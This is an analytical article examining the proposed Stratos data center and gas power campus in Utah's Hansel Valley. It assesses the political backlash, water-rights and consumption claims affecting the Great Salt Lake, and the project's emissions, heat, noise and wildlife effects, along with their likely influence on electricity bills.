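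People who advise the industry have reached a conclusion in between. Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) quoted a warning that opposition is "not something that you can just persuade away or educate on," but the advice that followed was to find out what a community cares about before choosing a site and to offer better terms. One adviser cited Microsoft as the model, Axios reported. After local opposition led Microsoft to abandon a project in Wisconsin, it promised to cover the electricity costs its data centers create and to replenish water. If such promises reduce opposition, then many opponents were worried about real harms, but if opposition doesn't fall even where companies keep their promises, Britschgi's diagnosis will be much more plausible.

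NIMBY is also the wrong word for part of the opposition, because it describes people who accept that something has to be built but don't want it near them. Britschgi himself wrote that people struggle to see why data centers need to go anywhere, which is a broader objection. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the local fights as a stand-in for anxiety about AI, jobs and the power of a few companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a national moratorium, fits that description. By Britschgi's account, Sanders expects data centers to work as intended and worries about who will lose as a result, which need not be called a phobia even if he is wrong about automation.

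### What the prediction depends on

The prediction that the backlash will grow depends only on companies continuing to propose data centers and people continuing to dislike them. If data centers turned out to pollute heavily and raise everyone's bills, the backlash would probably grow faster. Britschgi could therefore be right that opposition will grow even if he is wrong about whether it is justified. New bans would not show that the people voting for them were mistaken.

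Others made the same forecast. Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, also concluded in June that the backlash was just getting started.

### How Reason's case developed

As more governments restricted data centers, Reason's writers said more about what governments should do instead. In the spring, the magazine had argued that data centers had not yet raised electricity prices and that, if they did, the answer was to generate more power. A later article put it more bluntly: "Don't impose a moratorium. Produce more energy." This is a reasonable reply to people who worry about their bills, but it is much less help in Box Elder County, where new power plants are a large part of what people object to.

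On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a one-year halt to state environmental permits for data centers that need 50 megawatts or more, while the state writes new rules. Fortune (2026) reported that projects with existing permits were exempt. Reason objected that the pause would give the state time to create "a convoluted regulatory regime." But Britschgi's cover story had allowed for some regulation of externalities, so the disagreement with Hochul is partly about which rules to write and whether construction should stop in the meantime.

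The magazine also became more pessimistic about overriding local governments. In the cover story, Britschgi had praised the 1996 federal law that stopped towns from using zoning to block cellphone towers. A later Reason article said that state preemption, in which a state overrules local restrictions, had worked for housing but was unlikely to work for anything as unpopular as data centers.

In November, Reason reported that voters had approved bans on data centers, often in towns where nobody had built or proposed one. Later that month, it reported that Loudoun County, the main success story in Britschgi's cover article, had paused new approvals, even though data centers had cut residents' tax rates and helped pay for their schools.

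## Would the project use more water than the ranches do now?

Water was residents' main concern about Stratos, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026), and many paid $15 each to file an objection with the state. Britschgi argued in Reason that overall consumption would not rise because the developer would buy rights to water that ranchers already use. But a buyer can use a water right quite differently from the seller. Whether consumption would rise depends on how much water the ranch consumes today, which the two sides dispute.

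### Why a spring in the Hansel Valley matters to the Great Salt Lake

Rivers, springs and groundwater feed the Great Salt Lake, but it has no outlet, so water leaves only by evaporation. If people upstream consume water that would have reached the lake, it shrinks until evaporation from its smaller surface matches the water coming in.

In November 2022 the lake fell to its lowest level since settlers began keeping records in 1847. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Protest of Change Application a54385* (2026), the water became much saltier, and large numbers of the brine shrimp and brine flies that feed millions of migrating birds died. The dry lakebed is also the source of the toxic dust that Regan described. Also in November 2022, Governor Cox suspended new water rights in the lake's basin. Utah has since put more than $250 million into meters for outdoor water and at least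 $300 million into saving water on farms. Many Utahns therefore found it hard to understand why officials would welcome a huge industrial user at the lake's northern end.

The project's water would come mainly from Salt Wells Spring Stream. A spring is groundwater that has reached the surface, and groundwater matters more to the lake than scientists once thought. The conservation group behind FRIENDS of Great Salt Lake's *Protest of Change Application a54385* (2026) cited state geologists who now put the flow at 560,000 acre-feet a year, as much as 750% above earlier estimates. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot, and is about 325,851 gallons.)

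Locomotive Springs, a state wildlife area where observers have recorded 137 bird species, is about two miles from where the project would take its water. Pumping in the neighboring Curlew Valley has already caused a "substantial reduction" in the wildlife area's springs, the state engineer, Teresa Wilhelmsen, wrote in the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Order of the State Engineer For Application to Appropriate Water Number 13-4105* (2025). FRIENDS puts the loss at 80%. Wilhelmsen also warned that pumping large volumes from deep wells can weaken springs many miles away. The current Stratos application is for water from a stream, not a well, so this evidence shows that the springs are vulnerable, but not that the project would harm them.

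### How someone changes a water right in Utah

A Utah water right covers a particular source, place and purpose. An owner who wants to use the water for something else files a change application with the Utah Division of Water Rights, which Wilhelmsen heads. The division's *Application for Permanent Change of Water* covers changes to the point of diversion, place of use, nature of use and storage, and all owners of the right must sign it. This is why the division's *Change Application Tracker List* shows Bar H Ranch, which owns the main right, as the applicant for water that O'Leary Digital wants.

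Buying an old right is often easier than getting a new one. When Wilhelmsen rejected a series of requests for new rights near the lake in October 2025, she noted that an applicant could instead acquire an existing right and move it. But the buyer still needs her approval. She must consider:

- whether the change would impair other people's water rights or interfere with a more beneficial use
- whether the plan is physically and economically feasible, and whether the applicant can pay for it
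- whether the applicant filed in good faith and not to speculate
- whether the change would harm the public welfare, public recreation or the natural stream

The applicant has to persuade her on these points. Under a 2006 Utah Supreme Court ruling, this is true even if nobody objects.

The division publishes each application and gives the public 20 days to respond, according to the Utah Governor's Office. Anyone may file a formal protest for $15, whether or not they own water nearby, and may ask for a hearing. A letter of concern is free. The engineer can take up to 18 months to decide, and people who dislike the decision can challenge it in court.

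The number of protests does not decide the outcome. Wilhelmsen said in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026) that state water law limits what she can consider, though the Great Salt Lake can be a factor. A 2026 state law also gives less weight to objections about a project's broad effects. Rob Dubuc, general counsel of FRIENDS, said in the Daily Herald's *Data center new water rights law gives less weight to pushback* that his group could still protest to protect the lake because it usually relies on other parts of the law.

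### How the same right can consume more water

A diversion is water taken from a stream. Consumptive use, which Utah officials also call depletion, is the part of that water that never returns because it evaporates or goes into plants.

Suppose a ranch diverts 1,000 acre-feet of water a year to its pasture. Half is taken up by the grass or evaporates, and the other half seeps into the ground or runs back to the stream. The ranch then sells its water right to a factory, which diverts the same amount but evaporates 900 acre-feet in cooling towers. Only the purpose of the right has changed on paper, but the users and wetlands downstream now get 100 acre-feet instead of 500.

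The increase is larger if the ranch never used its whole right. If it normally diverted only 600 acre-feet and consumed 300, the factory would triple consumption without exceeding the amount the right allows. The season can matter too, since pasture needs water for part of the year and a power plant runs year-round. Utah's process is supposed to catch these increases. Wilhelmsen said she compares both the diversion and the depletion of the old and new uses.

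### The spring applications

Bar H Ranch filed its first application, for about 1,900 acre-feet of water a year, on 25 March 2026. The water would go to a 7.5 GW gas plant and a data center. The ranch promised not to increase the amount historically "diverted," but gave no figure for consumption. FRIENDS argued that the engineer should therefore assume the project would consume all the water it diverted.

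The division had received nearly 400 protests by the evening of 30 April, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns send state a deluge of concerns* (2026). By the following Tuesday it had more than 2,300, according to FOX 13's *More than 2,300 protest filings challenge water application*. The final total varies slightly by source. Campaigner Caroline Gleich put it at 3,800, the Standard-Examiner's *Company withdraws its bid for data center water* at about 3,900, and The Salt Lake Tribune's *Water rights request for massive Box Elder data center withdrawn* at nearly 4,000. These figures probably describe the same filings, rounded differently or counted at different times. The Standard-Examiner's estimate of $58,500 in fees works out to exactly 3,900 protests.

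A consultant for the owners of the right wrote to the division on Wednesday, 6 May. By the next morning, the day Reason published Britschgi's article, the division was treating the application as withdrawn. The consultant added that the applicant "fully intends to move forward with the project." Gleich pointed out that the withdrawal coincided with the new limits on protests taking effect, and that opponents would have to file again. The Governor's Office said the applicant wanted to refile with more information, and the timing doesn't prove that the developers were waiting for the law.

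KVNU reported that an applicant called Murray Hollow had meanwhile filed for 11 acre-feet from an unnamed spring, enough for about 20 Utah households. The request was for less than 1% of the amount the ranch had requested, but hundreds of people protested within hours of its publication, according to KSL's *Formal protests start to pour in*. Murray Hollow withdrew the request later in May. FRIENDS had urged people to oppose every request, whatever its size, because the group feared the developer would acquire its water in pieces and nobody would review the total.

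### What the October application adds

Bar H Ranch filed again on 15 October, this time with an engineering report. The new application covers a different right to the same stream, limited to 1,712 acre-feet a year. *Kevin O'Leary again claims his data center project will send more water* (Banta, 2026) gives the engineers' estimates for the finished campus, which would have 11 clusters of data centers and 7.5 GW of power. The campus would divert about 1,215 acre-feet a year and return 229 through treated wastewater and irrigation, leaving a net depletion of about 987.

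The estimates assume the plant will reuse water. The developer plans to recycle 90% of it, according to KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*. The developer would also build a pipeline about 2.5 miles long to carry unused water and return flows toward the downstream edge of the ranch, closer to the lake. If water use rises in proportion to power, the 1.5 GW first phase would consume about 197 acre-feet a year.

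These numbers are much better than what the public had in the spring, but O'Leary Digital hasn't finished the design they're based on or settled how it will generate power. Banta reported that earlier plans relied on combined-cycle gas plants, which use the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to make steam for another turbine. KSL also described the October plan as combined-cycle, but the engineering report it quoted described reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders, much as a car engine burns gasoline. These engines have no steam to condense, so the choice could change the campus's water needs considerably.

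### The servers and the power plants

The term "closed-loop cooling" applies to only part of the campus. In these systems, fluid carries heat from the servers through sealed pipes to outdoor equipment, where moving air cools the fluid before it returns. The operator fills the pipes once and occasionally tops them up or flushes them. Older data centers often evaporate water to remove heat, which works well but requires a steady supply. A dry, closed system uses far less water but needs more electricity for fans and chillers.

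The power plants also need cooling. A steam plant must turn its steam back into water after each pass through the turbine. Many plants do this with cooling towers, which evaporate water, while dry-cooled plants use large air-cooled condensers. The ranch stated in its first application that the water would be used "primarily for power generation," with only a portion for the data center. Power generation also accounts for most of the water use in the national figures in Britschgi's cover story. *Data centers’ hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reports the same pattern in an analysis by the sustainability nonprofit Ceres.

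A rough calculation shows how much the project's water use depends on how the power plants are cooled. At full output all year, 7.5 GW of plants would generate 65.7 million megawatt-hours. The projected 987 acre-feet is about 322 million gallons, so the whole campus would consume about 5 gallons per megawatt-hour. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a federal research center, has estimated that a combined-cycle gas plant typically consumes around 200 gallons per megawatt-hour with cooling towers and about 2 with dry cooling. The October figure is therefore believable for dry cooling. With cooling towers, the plants would need about 40,000 acre-feet a year, far more than the water right allows.

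Scientists had good reason to doubt the water claims made in the spring. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, calculated that the claims for a 3 GW facility implied a plant 97% more water-efficient than the best gas plant he could find, which he called "an extraordinary claim." He added that even closed-loop systems lose some water. The October estimate is 41 times the 24 acre-feet that, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, the developer's representatives were claiming at the time.

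### Is it like a large office complex?

The Utah Governor's Office wrote that the campus would use about as much water as a "large office complex," mostly for restrooms, sinks and employee facilities, with "no continuous water draw." Hilary Venable, MIDA's project manager, made the same office comparison to the county commissioners in April.

Palandjian, O'Leary Digital's chief executive, has since given a much higher upper limit. He told KSL in October that the finished project would consume under 900,000 gallons a day on average. That limit equals 328.5 million gallons a year, or about 1,008 acre-feet, which is consistent with the application's estimate of 987.

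If each office worker uses 15 gallons of water per working day, 250 days a year, the 2,000 permanent employees expected at Stratos would use about 23 acre-feet a year, very close to the 24 acre-feet that the developer's representatives mentioned in the spring. Comparing the project's water use to an office's may therefore be fair for the staff and perhaps the sealed server loops, but it is badly wrong for a campus with its own power plants. At the same rate per worker, 987 acre-feet would supply about 86,000 office workers, more than the population of Box Elder County.

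| | Acre-feet a year | What the number measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 office workers (illustration) | 23 | Water used |
| Developer's claim in the spring | 24 | Water used |
| October application, net | 987 | Consumption |
| Palandjian's ceiling | 1,008 | Consumption |
| October application, gross | 1,215 | Diversion |
| Ranch's right, October application | 1,712 | Legal limit on diversion |
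| Ranch's right, first application | 1,900 | Requested diversion |
| Rights the developers sought in the spring | 13,000 | Total rights |

FOX 13 reported in the spring that project representatives were trying to secure rights to 13,000 acre-feet of water. FRIENDS of Great Salt Lake's *File a protest against the Box Elder data center water rights application* (2026) lists these as 3,000 acre-feet on the site and 10,000 near Snowville. Developers may buy more rights than they need as a reserve, and Austin Pritchett of West GenCo, a partner in the project, said it would use only a "very small fraction" of them. But if 987 acre-feet is enough for the finished campus, it is unclear why the project sought rights to thirteen times as much. If the developer applies to use the Snowville water too, the October estimate will no longer describe the whole project.

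### What does the ranch consume now?

O'Leary Digital argues that 987 acre-feet is less than the ranch already depletes. Palandjian told KSL that the company had "capped our use below what the land consumes today" (*Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application*). He added that very little of the irrigation water leaves the ranch, and that the pipeline would deliver water that is now "lost on the flat."

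The five environmental groups that filed a joint protest on 1 December disagree. They argue that the water is connected to the lake and the surrounding wetlands, and that the project would divert some of it from both. Their press release overstated the planned diversion as 1,712 acre-feet. As Palandjian pointed out, that is the limit on the ranch's water right. The estimated diversion is 1,215 acre-feet.

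The missing number is the ranch's present depletion. If the ranch diverts its full 1,712 acre-feet, it must consume more than 58% of the water for the developer's claim to be true. If it diverts less, it must consume a larger share. The percentages in this table are only examples:

| Ranch's diversion (acre-feet) | Share consumed | Ranch's consumption | Effect of switching to Stratos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
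| 1,712 | 50% | 856 | 131 more consumed |
| 1,712 | 70% | 1,198 | 211 less consumed |
| 1,712 | 90% | 1,541 | 554 less consumed |
| 1,215 | 50% | 608 | 380 more consumed |
| 1,215 | 70% | 851 | 137 more consumed |
| 1,215 | 90% | 1,094 | 107 less consumed |

The developer's claim is plausible if the ranch uses most of its right and little of the water flows back. But FRIENDS and the Center for Biological Diversity argued in the spring that a ranch beside the lake probably returns much of what it diverts. They also found no water-use reports for the right on the division's website and no sign of irrigation on the ranch in its satellite map. That evidence concerned the right in the first application, so it doesn't directly show how the ranch has used the right in the October application.

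The pipeline could help the lake while leaving some wetlands drier. Water that spreads over the flat and evaporates never reaches the lake, but it may feed marsh plants and support the birds that live among them. The developer acknowledged in the application that it isn't clear how much of the piped water would reach the lake, but insisted that more would get there than in the past.

The volumes are small for the lake as a whole. Even if all 987 acre-feet were a new loss, they would equal less than 0.2% of the groundwater that flows in each year. Ben Abbott of Grow the Flow made a similar point about Utah's existing data centers, but he treats Stratos as an exception. KSL reported that he also had doubts about the October application. A campus that draws all its water from one stream could do local damage that wouldn't show up in statewide percentages, especially near springs that have already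 lost most of their flow.

### The protests so far

Close to 200 people objected within four days of the October filing, before the formal protest period opened. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that the division had received more than 900 formal protests by the 1 December deadline, and that thousands of people had signed on to them. Some people had pasted in text from activist apps, and a few had not removed the instructions.

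Other protests will be harder to dismiss because they concern the amount of water and who depends on it, which Wilhelmsen has to consider. Utah's Division of Wildlife Resources, which belongs to the same department as the state engineer's office, objected that the change appeared to be "an enlargement of the water right and place of use." It warned of harm to its water rights, to wildlife and to recreation during an extreme drought. The Bear River Canal Company, a major holder of water rights in northern Utah, argued that any new depletion would worsen the lake's low levels and hurt users with older rights on its tributaries. FRIENDS complained that the applicant had not evaluated the effect on Locomotive Springs. Wilhelmsen said she would probably hold a hearing, and she had made no decision by early December.

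If she approves the change, someone will still have to check what the campus uses. Palandjian promised to report actual withdrawals every year under Utah's new data center water transparency law. But withdrawals alone would not show whether the project consumed more than the ranch did, because consumption also depends on how much water returns. The developer promised in the application to measure and publish return flows as well, and the state could make that promise a condition of approval.

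Britschgi's claim that Stratos would not increase water consumption was premature. When he made it, neither application contained an estimate of consumption, and Bar H Ranch had just withdrawn the larger one. Buying an existing right limits what a developer can divert, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will consume no more than the seller did. The October application makes the claim more credible if the plants use dry cooling, the developer needs no other water and the ranch now consumes more than 987 acre-feet. Wilhelmsen could make the claim much safer by capping the project's consumption at the amount the ranch can prove it has been consuming. If she does, the protesters will deserve some of the credit, because they complained throughout the spring that nobody had given a consumption figure.

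## What would its gas plants do to air, climate, heat and noise?

When Britschgi called data centers a "low-impact land use" in Reason, he meant buildings that get their power from the grid and burn fuel on site only in backup diesel generators. People and animals near Stratos would live with a very large power plant as well as a data center.

### How much carbon dioxide?

A plant's yearly emissions depend on its capacity, its running hours, and the carbon dioxide it releases per megawatt-hour. Utah Clean Energy, a nonprofit that promotes renewable power, estimates in *Estimated Emissions and Water Consumption from the Proposed Stratos Data Center* that 9 GW of combined-cycle turbines would emit 30.2 million tons a year, and 9 GW of reciprocating engines 41 million. Running 9 GW all year produces 78.84 million megawatt-hours, so these totals equal about 0.38 and 0.52 tons per megawatt-hour.

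The developer has since limited the first phase to 1.5 GW. Running at full output for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would generate 13.14 million megawatt-hours and, at the same rates, emit about 5 million tons with turbines or 6.8 million with engines.

These are upper limits, since some generators would be spares. The table assumes the plants would run at 60% (the industry average) to 100% of capacity, the same range as a national estimate for on-site gas plants described by Fortune (2026). For comparison, Utah now emits about 55 million tons a year.

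| Gas capacity | Combined-cycle (million tons) | Engines (million tons) | Compared with Utah's emissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 GW, first phase | 3.0–5.0 | 4.1–6.8 | 5–12% |
| 7.5 GW, October plan | 15.1–25.2 | 20.5–34.2 | 27–62% |
| 9 GW, as approved | 18.1–30.2 | 24.6–41.0 | 33–75% |

The widely quoted 64% increase comes from Logan Mitchell, a climate scientist at Utah Clean Energy, who told Grist that a 9 GW plant would emit around 35 million metric tons. None of these figures includes methane that leaks from wells and pipes before the gas reaches the plant.

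Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. American power plants emit an average of about 0.37 tons per megawatt-hour, according to the US Energy Information Administration, almost the same as combined-cycle gas plants. A data center of the same size on an average grid would therefore be about as bad for the climate. Stratos is exceptional mainly because of its size and because all of its emissions would count as Utah's.

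Combined-cycle turbines, the cleaner option, are hard to get. Utah Clean Energy put the wait for them at five to seven years, while engines are available now. Fortune reported that because of the same backlog, data center developers are often planning single-cycle turbines, which waste more fuel. With only five years to finish its first power plant, O'Leary Digital may well have to start with one of the dirtier options. The October water application calls for fifteen 500-megawatt blocks, KSL reported, but it doesn't settle which kind of plant they would be.

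Gas supply may also limit the project. *What's at stake* (2026), a packet that opponents prepared for public comments, puts the Ruby Pipeline's capacity at 1.5 billion cubic feet a day and notes that it already serves utilities on the West Coast. Utah Clean Energy estimates that 9 GW of combined-cycle turbines would burn about 1.2 billion cubic feet a day. Engines with the emissions in the table would need about a third more, which exceeds the pipeline's entire capacity.

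Governor Cox wants only the first phase to run on gas, and O'Leary has said that solar, wind and batteries could supply "a percentage" of the power. Limiting gas to the first phase would keep the campus's emissions near the figure in the top row of the table, but MIDA's plan doesn't require that limit.

### What would the plants add to northern Utah's air?

When gas burns at high temperatures, nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine to form nitrogen oxides, or NOx. In summer, sunlight turns NOx and fumes from fuels and solvents into ozone, the main ingredient of smog. In winter, NOx helps form fine particles known as PM2.5, which get deep into the lungs and contribute to heart attacks and asthma. Northern Utah is especially prone to this winter pollution because of inversions, when a layer of warm air traps cold, dirty air in the valleys for days.

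In late 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved the Northern Wasatch Front, the urban area around Salt Lake City and Ogden, into its "serious" category for violating the federal ozone standard. The Hansel Valley is outside that area. A big new plant in a cleaner area must use the best available pollution controls and show that it won't push pollution over federal limits. Inside the violating area, it would also have to offset its emissions with cuts elsewhere.

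Estimates of the plants' NOx emissions depend on the equipment even more than the carbon estimates do. Utah Clean Energy expects 1,857 tons a year from 9 GW of combined-cycle turbines, about five times what all industry in Box Elder County emitted in 2020. Engines would emit 12,000 tons, as much as Utah's entire oil and gas industry. At the same rates, 1.5 GW would emit roughly 310 tons a year with turbines or 2,000 with engines.

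The engine figure comes from a state permit for another project. Joule Capital Partners broke ground in November 2025 on a 4 GW data center campus in Millard County, western Utah. According to *What's at stake*, the project's air-permit papers list 1,380 tons of NOx a year, and its emissions per megawatt-hour are about 6.5 times those of Lake Side, a combined-cycle plant in Utah. At the rate given in the packet, about 1 GW running all year would emit 1,380 tons, so the figure appears to cover only about a quarter of the campus.

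Kevin Perry, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Utah, was less worried. He expected that, with the best controls, Stratos would raise statewide NOx by just over 1% and PM2.5 by 2% to 3%, with little local effect, according to Cabrera in *Massive data center could increase Utah’s carbon emissions by 50%*. His figures are consistent with Utah Clean Energy's estimate for turbines because he compared the plants' emissions with those of every car, furnace and factory in the state, while Utah Clean Energy compared them with industrial emissions in one rural county. But if his 1% figure assumes turbines, engines would raise statewide NOx by around 7%.

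In October, EmPower Analytics Group published the only detailed health study of the project so far. It modeled both kinds of plant and estimated between 5 and 45 additional premature deaths a year, along with more asthma, heart attacks and hospital admissions. Walke (2026) presented the results in *Stratos Data Center Will Emit Air Pollution that’s Linked to Premature Deaths* for the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that commissioned the study. Mitchell told KSL that the pollution would reach all of northern Utah and parts of Idaho, Wyoming and Colorado.

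The study put the health costs at up to $690 million a year. That is about $15 million for each of the 45 deaths, roughly the value that federal agencies place on preventing a death. So most of the total is the value assigned to lives, and medical bills are only a small part.

O'Leary's representatives rejected the study because it assumed equipment they had not selected, according to KSL's *Study projects health impacts from proposed data center; O'Leary's team disputes findings*. Michael Cork, who runs EmPower, agreed that the two kinds of plant he modeled were "not necessarily the only two options". The objection has some merit, but it gives more reason to doubt the exact figures than to expect no deaths. The developer could do much to settle the dispute by naming the equipment and pollution controls it will install.

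The harm from a gas plant's pollution depends heavily on its location. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health estimated that pollution from the gas plant at the Vantage VA2 data center in northern Virginia would cause 3.4 to 6.5 additional deaths a year, mainly because so many people live nearby. That is about as many as EmPower's low estimate for the whole of Stratos. Because the Hansel Valley has a small population, fewer people would breathe the exhaust at its most concentrated, though it would still be harmful.

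The developer had not applied for an air permit when Utah Public Radio checked with the state two days after the county's vote, and no public report of an application had appeared by early December. Tim Davis, who heads Utah's Department of Environmental Quality, said in KSL's *Experts worry state regulations won't do enough to protect public* that a year of air monitoring must come before an application. Even if monitoring had begun the day after the vote, the developer could not have applied before May 2027.

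Dr. David Moench told KSL that the current federal limits don't protect people well enough. The clean-air nonprofit Breathe Utah asks in *The Stratos Project* whether regulators will count all the backup, temporary and permanent generators together. If they reviewed each one separately, they could approve many small sources without considering the total. The group also asks whether the campus would run on diesel until its gas plants are ready.

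### Would it heat the valley?

The campus would give off heat from its gas plants as well as its servers, because the plants turn only part of the fuel's energy into electricity. David Sailor, a geographer at Arizona State University, told the Arizona Daily Star that a plant gives off another 70 to 100 megawatts of heat for every 100 megawatts it delivers. People usually use the electricity far from the plant, in homes and businesses across a large region, but at Stratos all the heat would stay in one area, at least at first.

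Robert Davies, the Utah State University physicist who had questioned the project's water claims, estimated that it would release about 16 GW of heat, with 9 GW from the servers and 7 to 8 GW from the power plants. He compared this to the energy of 23 atomic bombs a day. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘So much worse than I even thought’* (2026), he predicted that the valley would warm by 5 degrees Fahrenheit during the day and by up to 28 degrees at night.

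The 16 GW figure is reasonable for an efficient plant at full output. Engines would burn about a third more gas, raising the total heat to about 22 GW. Davies said a nuclear plant would avoid the carbon dioxide but could release more heat because it is less efficient. The first phase would release about 2.7 GW of heat with efficient turbines.

The temperature estimates are much less certain. They came from what the Tribune called back-of-the-envelope calculations, and *Meet Stratos*, an online profile of the project, gives Davies's nighttime figure as up to 12 degrees instead of 28. A simple model shows why the answer can vary so much. The average warming is the heat released each second divided by the heat needed to warm the air passing through by one degree:

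ΔT = Q / (c × u × h × w)

Here Q is the heat in watts, u is the wind speed, h is the depth of air that the heat mixes into, and w is the width of the valley. It takes about 1,050 joules (c) to warm a cubic meter of air there by 1 degree Celsius. These examples assume a valley 10 kilometers wide and 16 GW of heat:

| Conditions (illustrative) | Wind (meters per second) | Depth of mixing (meters) | Average warming |
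| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer afternoon | 4 | 1,500 | 0.5°F |
| Calm night | 2 | 100 | 14°F |
| Calm night, very shallow layer | 2 | 50 | 27°F |

On a sunny afternoon, the heat mixes into a deep layer of air and the valley barely warms, although places close to the cooling equipment would get much hotter. On a calm night, cold air settles near the ground, and the same heat stays in a thin layer and warms it more. Warming of around 28 degrees would require nearly all the heat to stay within about 50 meters of the ground, but much of it would probably escape because hot exhaust rises. The first phase would cause about a sixth as much warming, or around 2 degrees on a calm night if the heat mixes through the lowest 100 meters of air.

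Other scientists have given lower figures. KSL's *Proposed mega data center draws concerns over 'heat island effect'* reported that Wei Zhang, a climate scientist at Utah State, described a heat island of 3 or 4 degrees that could shift local winds, but said the exact impact was unclear. ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reported that Sailor's team measured air temperatures upwind and downwind of ordinary data centers around Phoenix and found warming of up to 4 degrees. Data centers far smaller than Stratos therefore do warm the air around them, but nobody has measured warming close to 28 degrees.

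Davies and Ben Abbott of Grow the Flow worry that a warmer valley would lose its dew, dry out faster and become another source of dust. Abbott's comparison, that 28 degrees is the difference between Utah's climate and the Sahara's, describes the climate poorly because it relies on the worst nights. Even a few degrees of steady warming could still matter to ranchers in a place this dry. Davies said he might be getting something wrong and that the project was receiving "no due diligence." A weather model using the campus's real layout could test his estimate, but neither MIDA nor the developer has published one.

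O'Leary has promoted turbines cooled by air instead of water. Air cooling would help the lake, but it wouldn't reduce the heat, because the fans would blow it into the valley.

### How loud is 55 decibels?

A campus this size would have thousands of cooling fans and possibly thousands of engines. Mitchell calculated that supplying 9 GW would take about 3,600 industrial gas generators, which implies around 600 for the first phase.

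The county's agreement limits noise to 55 decibels, a little quieter than ordinary conversation. In 1974 the EPA recommended an average of no more than 55 decibels outdoors to avoid annoyance, using a scale that counts noise at night as 10 decibels louder because it is more disturbing then. A constant 55 decibels, day and night, scores about 61 on that scale, which is above the recommended level.

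Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the campus produced 55 decibels one mile from the machinery, the level would be about 49 decibels at two miles, 43 at four and 37 at eight. A quiet rural night can be below 30, so people several miles away might still hear the campus. Hills and air would absorb some of the sound, but low-pitched hums carry well, and the inversions that trap pollution can also bend sound back toward the ground.

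The limit would also get harder to meet as the campus grew. Running five times as much of the same machinery in the same place adds about 7 decibels. If the 1.5 GW phase were already at the limit, the developer would need quieter equipment, sound barriers or more distance to reach 7.5 GW.

Virginia has the most experience with data center noise. Many neighbors had complained about the constant noise from Vantage VA2 before anyone studied its pollution, according to Piedmont Environmental Council's *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers*. A 2024 study by the state legislature's audit commission, the source of Britschgi's comparison with office buildings, found that the noise can bother nearby residents because it never stops. It concluded that data centers are largely incompatible with residential areas. Stratos would have far fewer neighbors than a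 site in the Washington suburbs, but they are used to much quieter surroundings.

### Cattle, birds and open land

The site is now mostly grazing land. *Community unites over concerns about proposed Box Elder data center* (Martin, 2026) reports that opponents took reporters around the area in July to show them what they wanted to protect, including wildlife habitat. In KSL's *'Sacred,' 'pristine'*, they called the area "sacred" and "pristine." One stop was Lone Rock, once surrounded by the lake and now on dry lakebed. The area is not strictly pristine, given the ranching and the rocket tests nearby, but the valley has nothing resembling a city-sized power plant. *What's at stake* describes the land as ancestral territory of the Northwestern Band of the Shoshone Nation and says there is no public record of anyone consulting the tribe.

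Breathe Utah's concerns include pronghorn, mule deer, raptors and sagebrush habitat. New roads, fences and power lines could cut across animals' routes, and constant light and noise could drive animals away from undeveloped land. These risks are plausible but still unconfirmed, since nobody has published a wildlife survey showing which animals use the site and when.

The concern for birds is mostly about the lake. Some 10 million migratory birds stop there each year, New Lines Magazine reported. They include up to 60% of the world's Wilson's phalaropes, small shorebirds whose numbers have fallen by about 70% since the 1980s. In January 2026 the US Fish and Wildlife Service agreed to review whether the species needs federal protection and identified the lake's shrinking inflows as the main worry. The project's water use therefore probably matters more to phalaropes than its buildings do.

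The developer's supporters answer that most of the land will stay open, and the power plants do need little space. Lake Side occupies around 40 acres, and a 9 GW plant, with about 7.5 times its capacity, would need some 300 acres if it were equally compact. But open land between the buildings doesn't reduce exhaust or heat, and it reduces noise only for people far enough away. The Utah Governor's Office points out that Salt Lake City is closer to the lake than the data center would be, but that is little evidence of how a gas plant would affect the city or the lake. The county's dark-sky rules should reduce the glare.

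### Is this a "low-impact land use"?

The phrase describes the site of an ordinary data center on the grid fairly accurately, unless the building is close to homes, but it leaves out the power plants. *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths* (Edwards, 2026) describes an MIT study that traced data centers' electricity demand through the grid and estimated that the resulting pollution caused 650 premature deaths in 2023. Nebraska and Iowa had some of the highest death rates from this pollution, even though Virginia and Texas have the most data center demand. A county that hosts data centers can therefore avoid much of the harm they cause.

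Stratos looks better than the data centers in the same study when deaths are measured per unit of electricity. Data centers used 3.8% of American electricity that year, or about 160 terawatt-hours, so the study's estimate works out to around four deaths per terawatt-hour. EmPower's highest estimate for Stratos, 45 deaths, is about 0.6 per terawatt-hour if the campus runs at 9 GW all year, and 1.1 if it runs half the time. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large because the national grid still burns coal and few people live in the Hansel Valley. Someone who cared only about total deaths might prefer a remote gas-powered campus to the same servers on a grid with many coal plants.

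That is an argument for choosing a remote site, but Britschgi argued that the neighbors have little to complain about. The first phase alone, at 1.5 GW, would have a larger power plant than Lake Side, and the full 7.5 GW campus would have more generating capacity than any power station now operating in the United States. Its neighbors have good reason to ask what it would emit and how loud it would be, and the developer can't give them a firm answer until it chooses its equipment.

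## Do data centers raise other people's electricity bills?

The national findings on electricity bills that Britschgi cited stop at the end of 2024. Since then, the price of securing enough power plants for the mid-Atlantic states has jumped, and the independent monitor of the region's power market attributes much of the cost to data centers. Stratos, with its own power plants, could affect Utahns' bills only indirectly.

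### How one new customer changes everyone's rate

A household's bill is mainly its rate, in cents per kilowatt-hour, multiplied by the number of kilowatt-hours it uses. The rate covers generation (power plants and fuel), transmission (high-voltage lines that carry power long distances) and distribution (the local lines that deliver it). In some states, one utility owns all three parts, and regulators set a rate that covers its costs. In other states, the local utility runs the wires, and competing companies generate the power and sell it at wholesale.

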